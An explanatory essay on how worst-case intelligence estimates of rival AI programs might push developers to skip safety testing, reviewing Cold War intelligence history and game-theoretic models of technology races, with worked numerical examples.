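# Worst-case estimates of rival AI programs as a cause of hasty deployment

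## What worst-case assessment is and how it could hurry deployment

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI models, called frontier models. Each company knows much less about its competitors' work than its own, because it can study what they release but not the models they only use or test internally. Governments have the same trouble following AI programs in other countries.

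A government or company that cannot see what a rival has built may assume the worst, decide that it is about to lose, and deploy its own AI before anyone has made it safe. Making it safe includes testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and looking for signs of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Deployment is hasty when a developer puts a system to use before doing the safety work it would otherwise have done. This includes internal use, such as when a company uses a half-tested model for its own research.

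### From secrecy to haste

Worst-case assessment could hurry deployment through a series of steps. A rival works in secret, and the evidence that gets out is ambiguous. Analysts or executives adopt the most alarming reading of it. Their leaders conclude that the rival is close to dangerous AI, and someone cuts testing short to keep up. Any of these steps might not happen, so the argument needs evidence for each.

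Secrecy is the easiest part of the argument to believe, but its extent matters. The useful measure is the detection lag, the time between a rival's action and others learning of it. A two-year lag leaves plenty of room for worst-case guesses, unlike a three-week one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because the progress sits in datasets, private code and computing clusters.

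Ambiguity is a separate matter, since even a model that outsiders can examine may be hard to judge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that measurements of AI's abilities are imprecise and often inaccurate, so governments will probably reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Evidence of this ambiguity would be competent outsiders placing the same rival far apart, in test scores or in months.

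A few alarming estimates do not show that estimators habitually read ambiguous evidence as alarming, since each estimate may have been correct or an honest mistake. Showing a habit requires comparing a series of past estimates with what investigators later found, including cases in which the estimators underrated their rival. Kreps writes that states assume the worst when they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, but she bases this on international relations theory, not on any record of AI estimates.

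Leaders then have to believe the estimate, or at least act on it, and they often don't. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, a classic article on intelligence failures, blamed the major ones mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Leaders could also dismiss a frightening estimate of a rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as science fiction for as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. A record of what leaders thought at the time would settle whether an estimate influenced them. A private record would be better, because a leader who wants looser rules for some other reason can always mention a rival in public.

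Evidence for the last link would be a developer that did less safety work than it had planned because of what it believed about a rival. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, gives a partial example in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Companies' reports on new models describe outside testing that lasts days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Brundage attributes some of the change to more mature testing procedures and some to competition. But this is commercial competition among companies that can buy and inspect one another's products, so the shorter tests are weak evidence that anyone feared a hidden program.

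### Best estimates, worst cases and their relatives

Suppose an American lab learns that a Chinese company has bought far more computing power for training or running AI than its public products seem to need. The company may expect many more customers, it may have wasted its money, or it may be secretly training a model well ahead of anything it has released.

A best estimate weighs each possibility by how probable it is. The lab's analysts might put the secret model at 5% and the duller explanations at 95%. A worst-case assessment treats the most dangerous account of a rival that the evidence allows as if it were the most likely. Because nothing they have seen rules out the secret model, the analysts report that the company is training it. The best estimate still includes that danger at 5%, which can justify considerable expense if the consequences are bad enough.

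Mirror-imaging is assuming that a rival wants, believes and does what you would in its place. The lab's executives would spend spare compute on AI that speeds up AI research, so they assume the Chinese company is doing so. Similarly, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), American estimators in the 1950s projected their own preferences and industrial strengths onto the Soviet Union and inflated their forecasts of its nuclear forces. Mirror-imaging can also make a rival look weaker than it is. In the 1960s the American official Walt Rostow reasoned that North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, now had industry to protect and therefore something to lose. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, cites this remark in describing how badly Washington misjudged the punishment the North would accept to reunify the country.

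Threat inflation is presenting a threat as larger or more certain than the available evidence supports. The lab's chief executive does this when he tells a Senate committee that the secret model exists and leaves out the 5%. An analyst can make a worst-case assessment privately and in good faith, whereas threat inflation involves telling others, whether or not the speaker believes the claim. Rendall and colleagues suspect that American talk of a race with China comes both from people who believe it and from people who don't. They note how much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it with past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

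In a security dilemma, one side's steps to protect itself make the other feel less safe. The lab rushes its next model out purely as a precaution, and the Chinese company, which had bought the chips for its customers, now has a reason to start the secret program. The best-known treatment of the idea is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which adds that leaders who do not understand the dilemma make it worse. They believe everyone can see their peaceful purpose, so when a rival objects to their weapons, they take the objection as proof that the rival is aggressive.

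All these judgements depend on both what a rival can do and what it intends to do, which are easy to confuse. A company may have the compute to train a dangerous model but no plan to do so, or a plan but not enough compute. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff's chapter in a CIA volume, describes a series of American estimates from 1946 to 1952 that covered the Soviet capacity to attack but not the likelihood of war. The estimators used worst cases, usually set one and a half to two years in the future, and kept postponing the date of danger as the years passed. In April 1950 the CIA did address intentions, judging that even having 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The drafters of NSC 68, the main American policy paper of the early Cold War, used the agency's estimate of the number of bombs but ignored its judgement about their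 use. Two months later, under pressure from the other intelligence offices, the CIA dropped that judgement.

### Why estimates might lean towards alarm

The usual explanation for worst-case estimates is that missing a threat does more harm than raising a false alarm. Garthoff says American analysts sometimes leaned towards the most plausible worst case. They thought this prudent because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more defence than necessary. He counts this reasoning among the main causes of the "missile gap", the greatly exaggerated American forecasts of Soviet missiles around 1960. Nobody had directly asked whether policy should address the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, and analysts sometimes made that choice in place of the policymakers it belonged to.

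Garthoff is writing about the consequences of an error for the country, but the analyst faces consequences too. People soon forget a false alarm, but if an attack comes, investigators will want to know who played down the threat. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues came to him predicting war, and every year he told them they were wrong. He was mistaken only twice, which is an excellent forecasting record, but those two mistakes were presumably about the world wars.

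However, false alarms can discredit the people who raise them, and Betts gives an example. Israel's commanders thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than they did that October, but none came in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his intelligence officers over the false alarm and could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right and Egypt and Syria attacked. Analysts who remember this case have a reason not to raise an alarm. The incentive to overestimate is therefore plausible and probably common, but not universal, and anyone who relies on it in an argument about AI should show that it operates in the particular agency or company.

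Officials can also misjudge probabilities when they have no incentive to. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Friedman also asked some questions in two opposite versions. For example, half the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%, but over 280 such questions they came to 110%, so the officials were too ready to believe whichever statement they were given.

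Friedman suggests that this tendency to lean towards yes may contribute to threat inflation. That could happen if analysts are mostly asked whether the rival is close, but the same people would presumably lean towards yes if asked whether the rival is far behind, too. The answers were also quick survey responses, without the discussion and review that go into a real intelligence estimate.

### A worked example

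Take a developer that must decide whether to finish its safety testing. The numbers are invented. If it finishes, its own system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and if it hurries, 10%. Waiting has its own danger. Should the rival turn out to be close to dangerous AI, a developer that waited has a 50% chance of a loss equally bad, and hurrying would have prevented that loss. Call the probability that the rival is close *p*. Ignoring the small chance that both misfortunes happen together, the risks are:

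- if the developer hurries: 10%
- if the developer waits: 2% + (50% × *p*)

Waiting and hurrying are equally safe when 50% × *p* = 8%, which means *p* is 16%. Hurrying is safer only if *p* is higher.

| Probability that the rival is close | Risk if the developer waits | Risk if it hurries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 16% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 27% | 10% |
| 100% | 52% | 10% |

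With a best estimate of 5%, the developer should wait. If it instead treats the worst case as certain, it will go by the bottom row and hurry, raising the risk it runs from 4.5% to 10% even though the evidence is the same.

The 16% depends on the assumption that the two losses are equally bad. Someone who thinks losing to the rival would be four times as bad as an accident should hurry whenever *p* is above 4%, so even a best estimate of 5% is enough. Someone who thinks it would be half as bad should wait until *p* passes 32%. A developer may therefore hurry because it thinks coming second would be very bad, without making a worst-case assessment. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was partly about how bad coming second would be. As Jervis recounts, opponents of a crash program thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought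 a Soviet lead made catastrophe nearly certain. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning about AI, that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of it if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. Better intelligence about the rival would help a developer that has misjudged *p* more than one that finds coming second unacceptable.

The 5% estimate may be unreliable too. When the officials in Friedman's surveys gave statements a 10% chance of being true, 32% of them were true. If the developer's analysts were that badly calibrated, the real probability could be above 16%, and hurrying would be correct. The survey figure depends on the mix of true and false statements in the questions, so nobody should apply it directly to secret AI programs, but it shows that a low estimate can be as overconfident as a high one.

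### Preparing for the worst and acting as if it were true

The general case for worst-case planning is strong. Jervis, in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, observes that even a state certain of its neighbours' good intentions today must consider that they may turn aggressive later. Intentions can change in a week, much faster than the years it takes to build defences. In the 1930s, for example, fear of Germany was justified, and the people who worried about provoking it were wrong. British leaders thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War. Jervis says their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany that accepted the existing order, but that it helped destroy Europe.

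In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) apply worst-case thinking to crises driven by AI. They argue that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but still failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. They want officials to debate AI strategy with humility, and they want practical steps now that would make a bad surprise easier to handle. They accept that nobody can know AI's path with certainty and, despite the title, do not ask anyone to believe the worst.

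The developer with a 5% estimate can prepare for the possibility that its rival is close. It can guard its models better against theft, hire more testers so that a full round of tests takes less time, pay for better information about the rival, and write down in advance what evidence would change its mind. These steps cost money but are worth taking even if the rival turns out to be years behind. Skipping the tests, unlike these steps, moves the chance of disaster from 2% towards 10%, and it makes sense only if the rival is likely to be close.

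The old argument that worst-case estimates serve as insurance fails for AI, because deploying a system hastily to guard against a rival may itself risk catastrophe. A country that buys too many missiles because it overestimated its rival has wasted money and perhaps frightened its neighbour, but the mistaken estimate does not make the missiles more likely to go off by accident. Betts, who was not writing about AI, listed worst-case analysis among the popular cures for intelligence failure that either demand too much of leaders' time or create new problems while solving old ones.

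The arithmetic above also assumes that the developer's choice does not affect *p*, but hurrying may make the rival hurry too. Garthoff found the same omission in the American estimates. With rare exceptions, their writers did not consider that Soviet programs might be partly a response to American ones, or that their own estimates, by shaping American policy, could increase the threat they were measuring. Rendall and colleagues raise the same possibility about China, which may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Suppose that the developer's haste leads the rival to skip its own tests, and that this adds 8 percentage points to everyone's risk of disaster. Hurrying then carries an 18% risk, and the threshold for hurrying doubles to 32%.

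Jervis reprints a British army memorandum from 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would follow if Britain built one alone, if Russia did, and if both did, and he concluded in favour of building. He never considered that neither might build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. A developer who assumes the worst about a rival similarly leaves out the outcome in which both sides finish their tests. That outcome is hard to reach when neither can see whether the other is waiting. Jervis thought inspection could help where each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, because it relieves immediate fears and gives some warning of later dangers, though it cannot guarantee what the other side will want in ten years.

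## Models of a race in which rivals' progress is uncertain

A developer deciding how much testing to skip has to guess what its rival will do, and the rival has to make the same guess about the developer. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. A modeller specifies who is competing, what each competitor knows and what each wants, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. Several researchers have modelled races for dangerous technology this way and found that competitors sometimes take more risk when they know more about each other. This finding complicates the claim that secrecy causes haste.

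### A race between speed and caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model from which much of the later work starts. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, and the race runs as follows:

1. Chance gives each team a capability somewhere between 0 and a fixed maximum, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
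3. Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losing teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never deploy an AI.

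A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus the enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the team minds that outcome. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

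### Lead divided by enmity

Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability *d*, its safety level *s* and the enmity *e*. The laggard can still finish first if it takes so few precautions that it makes up the gap, which means setting its own safety just below *s* − *d*. It has two options to compare:

- overtaking, worth the laggard's own chance of avoiding disaster: *s* − *d*
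- staying behind, worth the leader's chance of avoiding disaster, marked down for enmity: (1 − *e*) × *s*

Staying behind is at least as good if *s* − *d* is no more than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* being no more than *d* ÷ *e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *d* ÷ *e*, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, the laggard would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, and winning that way would be worth about 0.2 to it. Losing is worth half of 0.4, also 0.2, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.6, the laggard could have won with just under 0.4, and would have preferred that to losing, which would be worth 0.3. The leader therefore accepts the higher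 risk to keep the laggard from cutting safety to win, even though the laggard doesn't end up doing so.

Enmity matters as much as the lead. Bova and colleagues propose that AI companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits, so that they have less to compete for. If such a promise halved enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, a leader with the same lead of 0.2 would choose a safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

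Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model never misjudge the gap, so the following example uses the formula but is not one of their results. Suppose the real lead is still 0.2, but alarming reports convince the leader that it is only 0.05. The leader sets its safety at 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%. The leader gains nothing from the extra risk, because with a real gap of 0.2 the laggard could not have won even by dropping every precaution.

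A leader can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate its rival. If it believes its lead is 0.4, it will choose a safety of 0.8. If the laggard knows the truth, it will win by choosing a safety of just under 0.6. The chance of disaster falls to about 40%, which is better for the world than the 60% under correct beliefs, but the leader loses a race it could have won, and its payoff drops from 0.4 to 0.3. An intelligence agency that serves the leader therefore has reason to worry about underestimating the rival, even though overestimating the rival is the mistake that endangers everybody.

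A developer might also come to believe that it is behind. In the equilibrium the laggard's safety is the leader's safety minus the gap, which keeps the leader from relaxing. If the enmity is 0.5, a developer that trusts its own estimate of the gap behaves like this:

| What the developer believes | Safety it chooses |
|---|---|
| It is 0.5 ahead | 1 |
| It is 0.2 ahead | 0.4 |
| It is 0.05 ahead | 0.1 |
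| It is 0.05 behind | 0.05 |
| It is 0.2 behind | 0.2 |
| It is 0.5 behind | 0.5 |

In these models, a developer takes the most risk when it believes the race is almost level. A developer that believes it is far behind takes more care than one that believes it is just behind, because cutting corners would not win it the race. An alarming estimate of a rival's progress therefore produces haste if it convinces a comfortable leader that the race is nearly level, but a still more alarming estimate could make the developer give up on winning. Real people may not give up so easily. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind in a laboratory race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

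### The danger of knowing more

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Total ignorance sounds odd, but they thought it close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what money and talent they had but not how hard the problem was. With two teams, the safety levels (never above 1) are:

- knowing nobody's capability: the maximum possible capability ÷ (2 × enmity)
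- knowing only one's own: one's own capability ÷ (1 + enmity)
- knowing everyone's: the leader's lead ÷ enmity

The maximum possible capability enters because it determines how much corner-cutting can achieve. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 point to a team's score. That is decisive if capabilities run from 0 to 0.5, and much less so if they run from 0 to 4. Putting numbers into the paper's formulas for two teams gives these average chances of disaster:

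| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nobody's | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that does not know whether it is strong or weak cannot tell when cutting corners would benefit it. Knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own in the third and fourth rows, where enmity is moderate and corner-cutting strongly affects who wins, and more dangerous in the other rows.

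A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which is rare if capabilities vary widely. When everyone's capability is known, by contrast, the leader takes big risks whenever its rival is close, which can happen whether both are strong or weak. Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information".

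Knowing a rival's capability can lead a team to choose more safety or less. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the team's capability is 1, out of a possible 2. If the team cannot see its rival's capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it could see that the rival's capability was 0.2, it would choose 0.8, and if it saw 0.9, it would choose 0.1.

This complicates the claim that secrecy causes haste, but it doesn't refute it. In the model, teams that cannot see their rivals still know exactly how likely each possibility is, and they weigh them all to make a best estimate. Arguments about AI usually link not knowing what a rival has with assuming the worst about it, but the model includes only the first, which it finds is often harmless and sometimes protective. If the team in the example always assumed that its unseen rival stood at 0.9, it would choose a safety of 0.1 every time, including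 the many times when the rival was weak, and secrecy would then be more dangerous than openness.

Anyone who blames secrecy for hasty deployment therefore has to show that people fill the gap in their knowledge with alarming guesses. Even if they do, publishing the truth will calm them only where the truth is reassuring, and two developers that really are level will learn just that. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to share what they know where enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it secret where enmity is high or capability matters a lot. They added that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and so to agree to stop racing.

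### Adding luck

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however narrow the margin. Real research involves luck, and a weaker team may stumble on the right idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model to allow for this. Two states compete, and each one's performance is again its capability minus its safety level, but performance now changes only the odds of winning. If *k* is a state's performance, *j* its rival's and *m* the "decisiveness" of the race, then:

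- chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × (*k* − *j*)))

Decisiveness, *m*, measures how much a small advantage raises a state's chance of winning. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state has about a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety becomes its lead divided by the enmity, as in the original model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing safety is then more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. In their simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, open races were safer than secret ones when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher. When *m* is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives roughly a 65% chance of winning.

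An open race, in which states know each other's capabilities, is dangerous when they are nearly tied. If the race is very decisive, a little extra speed settles a near-tie, so both states drop their precautions. If luck matters more, the same extra speed hardly changes the odds, and both become careful again. In a secret race, where each state knows only its own capability, states cannot tell whether they are nearly tied, and their caution recovers more slowly as luck matters more. A race in which states know no one's capability, including their own, was still never more dangerous than a secret race.

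Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's life and to rise as researchers learn what the technology requires. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and by their account it then gave up some safety for speed. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would do the most good while the outcome is distant and could become dangerous near the end.

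Their other historical cases fit less well. They argue that Soviet secrecy and boasting about missiles in the 1950s led the United States to think it was behind and to build fast. By 1961 it knew it was ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. South Africa's hidden nuclear program, by contrast, set off no race because nobody knew how far it had got. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the Soviet satellite program was ahead but within reach, and Eisenhower sped up an American program that he had not treated as urgent. The missile case is closest to worst-case assessment, but the United States was mistaken about its rival, while the states in the model know the true odds. The United States also responded mostly by building more missiles, which is different from skipping safety work.

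Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the basic model in a way that suits AI better. In their version, the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests during the race. Safety falls further because each state has less reason to be careful when its rival's carelessness can still cause a disaster. Companies that use powerful internal models before anyone has won the race are in roughly this position.

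### A race that takes time

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race over many periods in which each state can wait until it understands the technology better. There are three levels of knowledge, and in every period each state has a fixed chance of moving up one level. Each state knows its own level and its rival's, but not when the next advance will come or whether a deployment will work. A state at the highest level can deploy safely. Below that level, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing.

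In one numerical example, a developer that deploys its most powerful version runs an 11% risk of disaster, while deploying a version one step weaker reduces the risk to 1%. A laggard at the lowest level has only one version, so it runs the 11% risk if it deploys now. Once it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version at a 1% risk, because that version is then one step below its best. A level race can therefore be safer than one with a leader and a laggard, contrary to what the lead-divided-by-enmity formula suggests.

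This happens only if enmity is high and the laggard's crude technology has a decent chance of winning. If the laggard cares less about losing, or its technology is too weak, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up. A third model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), supports the original view that states are most tempted to cut corners when they are neck and neck. In this model, uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes pausing rational in more cases.

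These disagreements matter for worst-case assessment because the same exaggerated estimate of a rival can have opposite effects. A developer that is ahead might believe it is well behind. Under the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, it may then give up on overtaking and take more care. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, it would gamble on deploying whatever it has if the rivalry were bitter enough. States in that model never misjudge each other's level, so this application also goes beyond what Stafford and colleagues showed.

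Leaders can also hurry when they aren't afraid of falling behind. Stafford and colleagues found that a leader facing a reckless laggard sometimes deploys early to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A government that exaggerates how careless its rival is could deploy too early for this reason, even if its estimate of the rival's technology were perfect.

A developer's estimate of its own system's risk also matters. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues found that both states always deployed their most powerful version if its risk of disaster was below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard held back, and above 20% the leader did too. Making the technology slightly safer can therefore increase the overall danger by tempting states to use it. A developer that underestimates its own system's risk will hurry for the same reason, whatever it believes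 about its rivals.

### When a developer chooses what to reveal

The models described so far fix in advance what each side knows, but developers choose what to publish. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) modelled a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the world. A warning helps defenders, for instance to repair vulnerable software. It also gives a rival evidence that the laboratory has made progress, since advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often.

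The confirmed danger makes rushing more dangerous for the rival, but catching up also becomes more valuable because the laboratory may be ahead. Ding found that the rival speeds up, at least some of the time, if dangerous findings are a strong enough sign of progress. Laboratories with the most valuable leads know this and keep quiet more often, so a sensible rival slightly discounts a warning as a sign of progress. A rival that assumed the worst would instead treat each warning as proof that it was losing.

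Even so, Ding argues that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk when a laboratory's only reward for warning its rival is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt both. Such a laboratory will warn only when the protection outweighs the extra haste. Payments for warnings can upset this balance because, although they produce more warnings, they can also make the rival speed up after a larger share of them.

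There is a little real-world evidence of such reactions. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI changed its plans because of a rumour about a rival, though a mathematics project does not involve skipping safety tests. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI soon expanded its program giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools. According to Ding, it is impossible to establish from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

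Information about rivals can also help teams hold back, which a model of a single race cannot capture. Armstrong and colleagues have their teams choose only once, so, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out, their model does not address whether teams can watch and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) found that when firms can slow down together and keep checking on each other, hidden internal capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Openness could therefore allow two teams to stop racing, even though it would be harmful if both were determined to race.

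### From model teams to real governments

No competitor in these models habitually overestimates its rival. Competitors may be uncertain, but they know the correct odds and reason from them without error. One can put a false belief into a formula, as in the example of the leader that mistakes a lead of 0.2 for one of 0.05, and calculate how much harm it would do. But the formula doesn't measure how often governments hold such beliefs or act on them.

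The models also treat each country or company as a single decision-maker. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a game between two countries that direct their companies, have the same information and perceive the benefits and risks in the same way. They acknowledge that this leaves out much of the real situation. In a real government, analysts, officials and leaders may view the rival differently, and the official estimate may be a compromise between them, as it was when other offices pressed the CIA to drop its 1950 judgement of Soviet intentions.

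The model also simplifies by treating precautions as a straight subtraction from speed. Some safety work does delay a release, but some finds faults that would have caused longer delays later. AI companies also release models every few months, so the race between them does not end with one launch, and a company that comes second in the spring may be first by the autumn. If coming second is a temporary setback, enmity is lower than people assume when they talk of a final victory, and the formula gives a higher level of caution.

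The numbers in these models are the hardest part to apply to the real AI race. A lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of the speed a team would gain by abandoning all its precautions, and nobody has measured the gap between American and Chinese developers in those terms. Enmity and decisiveness are no easier to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness helps when decisiveness is below 6, but officials have no way of telling whether decisiveness in the AI race is 3 or 30.

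## Models of stopping when a rival's restraint is hard to see

The teams in the race models above never stop and choose only how many precautions to take. Real developers and governments could also stop, or slow down until safety work catches up. Whether stopping makes sense may depend on whether the rival will stop too, which is hard to know if the rival works in secret.

### When beliefs about the rival matter

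Suppose two sides must each choose whether to stop or race, and neither can see the other's choice. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to the side choosing.

| | The rival stops | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 1 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

Call the probability that the rival stops *q*. Then:

- stopping is worth 10*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 9*q*
- racing is worth 8*q* + 4 × (1 − *q*) = 4 + 4*q*

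Stopping is better only if *q*, the probability that the rival stops, is above 60%. A side whose best estimate of *q* is 80% should stop, because its expected payoff is 8.2 from stopping and 7.2 from racing. If it instead assumes the worst case, that the rival will race, it races too. When both sides reason this way, each gets 4 instead of the 10 it would get if both stopped. Each then sees the other racing, which seems to confirm its fear.

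A side whose best estimate is a 40% chance that its rival will stop should race, just as a side that assumes the worst should. Stopping while the rival races is the worst outcome in the table, so assuming that the rival will race is a mistake only if the rival was likely to stop.

If the value of racing alone rises from 8 to 12, racing becomes better whatever the rival does, since 12 beats 10 and 4 beats 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would still be better off if both stopped, but neither will stop even if it is certain that the other has. A worst-case assessment of the rival's intentions makes no difference here, because an accurate one would lead to the same choice. The original table is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side would stop if it were sure the other would too.

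Whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how the gain from racing alone compares with the danger it creates. In the two-country game of Abraham and colleagues, suppose that finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 4, and a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%. Speeding up then gains it 20% of the difference between first and second place, or 1.2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected harm from hurried development is less than 1.2, and in a trust dilemma if it is more.

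In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the race is a trust dilemma if a newly built superintelligence is likely enough to cause a disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster must be above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect this threshold, but it does affect how sure a side must be that its rival will stop before it should stop too. For example, if the chance of disaster is 20% and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, then with the post's payoffs, a side that thinks losing is as bad as winning is good should stop if it is at least 44% sure its rival will. A side that thinks losing is four times as bad as that needs to be 67% sure.

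Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a trust dilemma, so the difficulty is making each side confident enough that the other will hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy, because one side's waiting does not make a catastrophe any less likely. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a government that waits avoids a war, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

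The disagreement is therefore largely about whether one side's restraint makes anyone safer. Holding back helps a good deal if the rival would hold back too, or if two reckless projects are more dangerous than one. Otherwise, the rival builds the dangerous system anyway and holding back gains nothing. Abraham and colleagues assume that a second hurried project adds nothing to the danger created by the first, so in all their games a country that expects its rival to speed up will speed up too. They list this assumption among those that might change their results.

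### Firms that can stop only once

In *Racing to Ruin*, published in July 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms watch each other over time. The game runs as follows:

1. Both firms develop their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart.
2. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's improves.
3. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. The danger depends on the more advanced firm's technology and can grow as that technology advances.
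4. Once both have stopped, the danger is over.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a definite end. At some point, further progress is not worth the danger, even to a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see it and stop too, so neither goes further.

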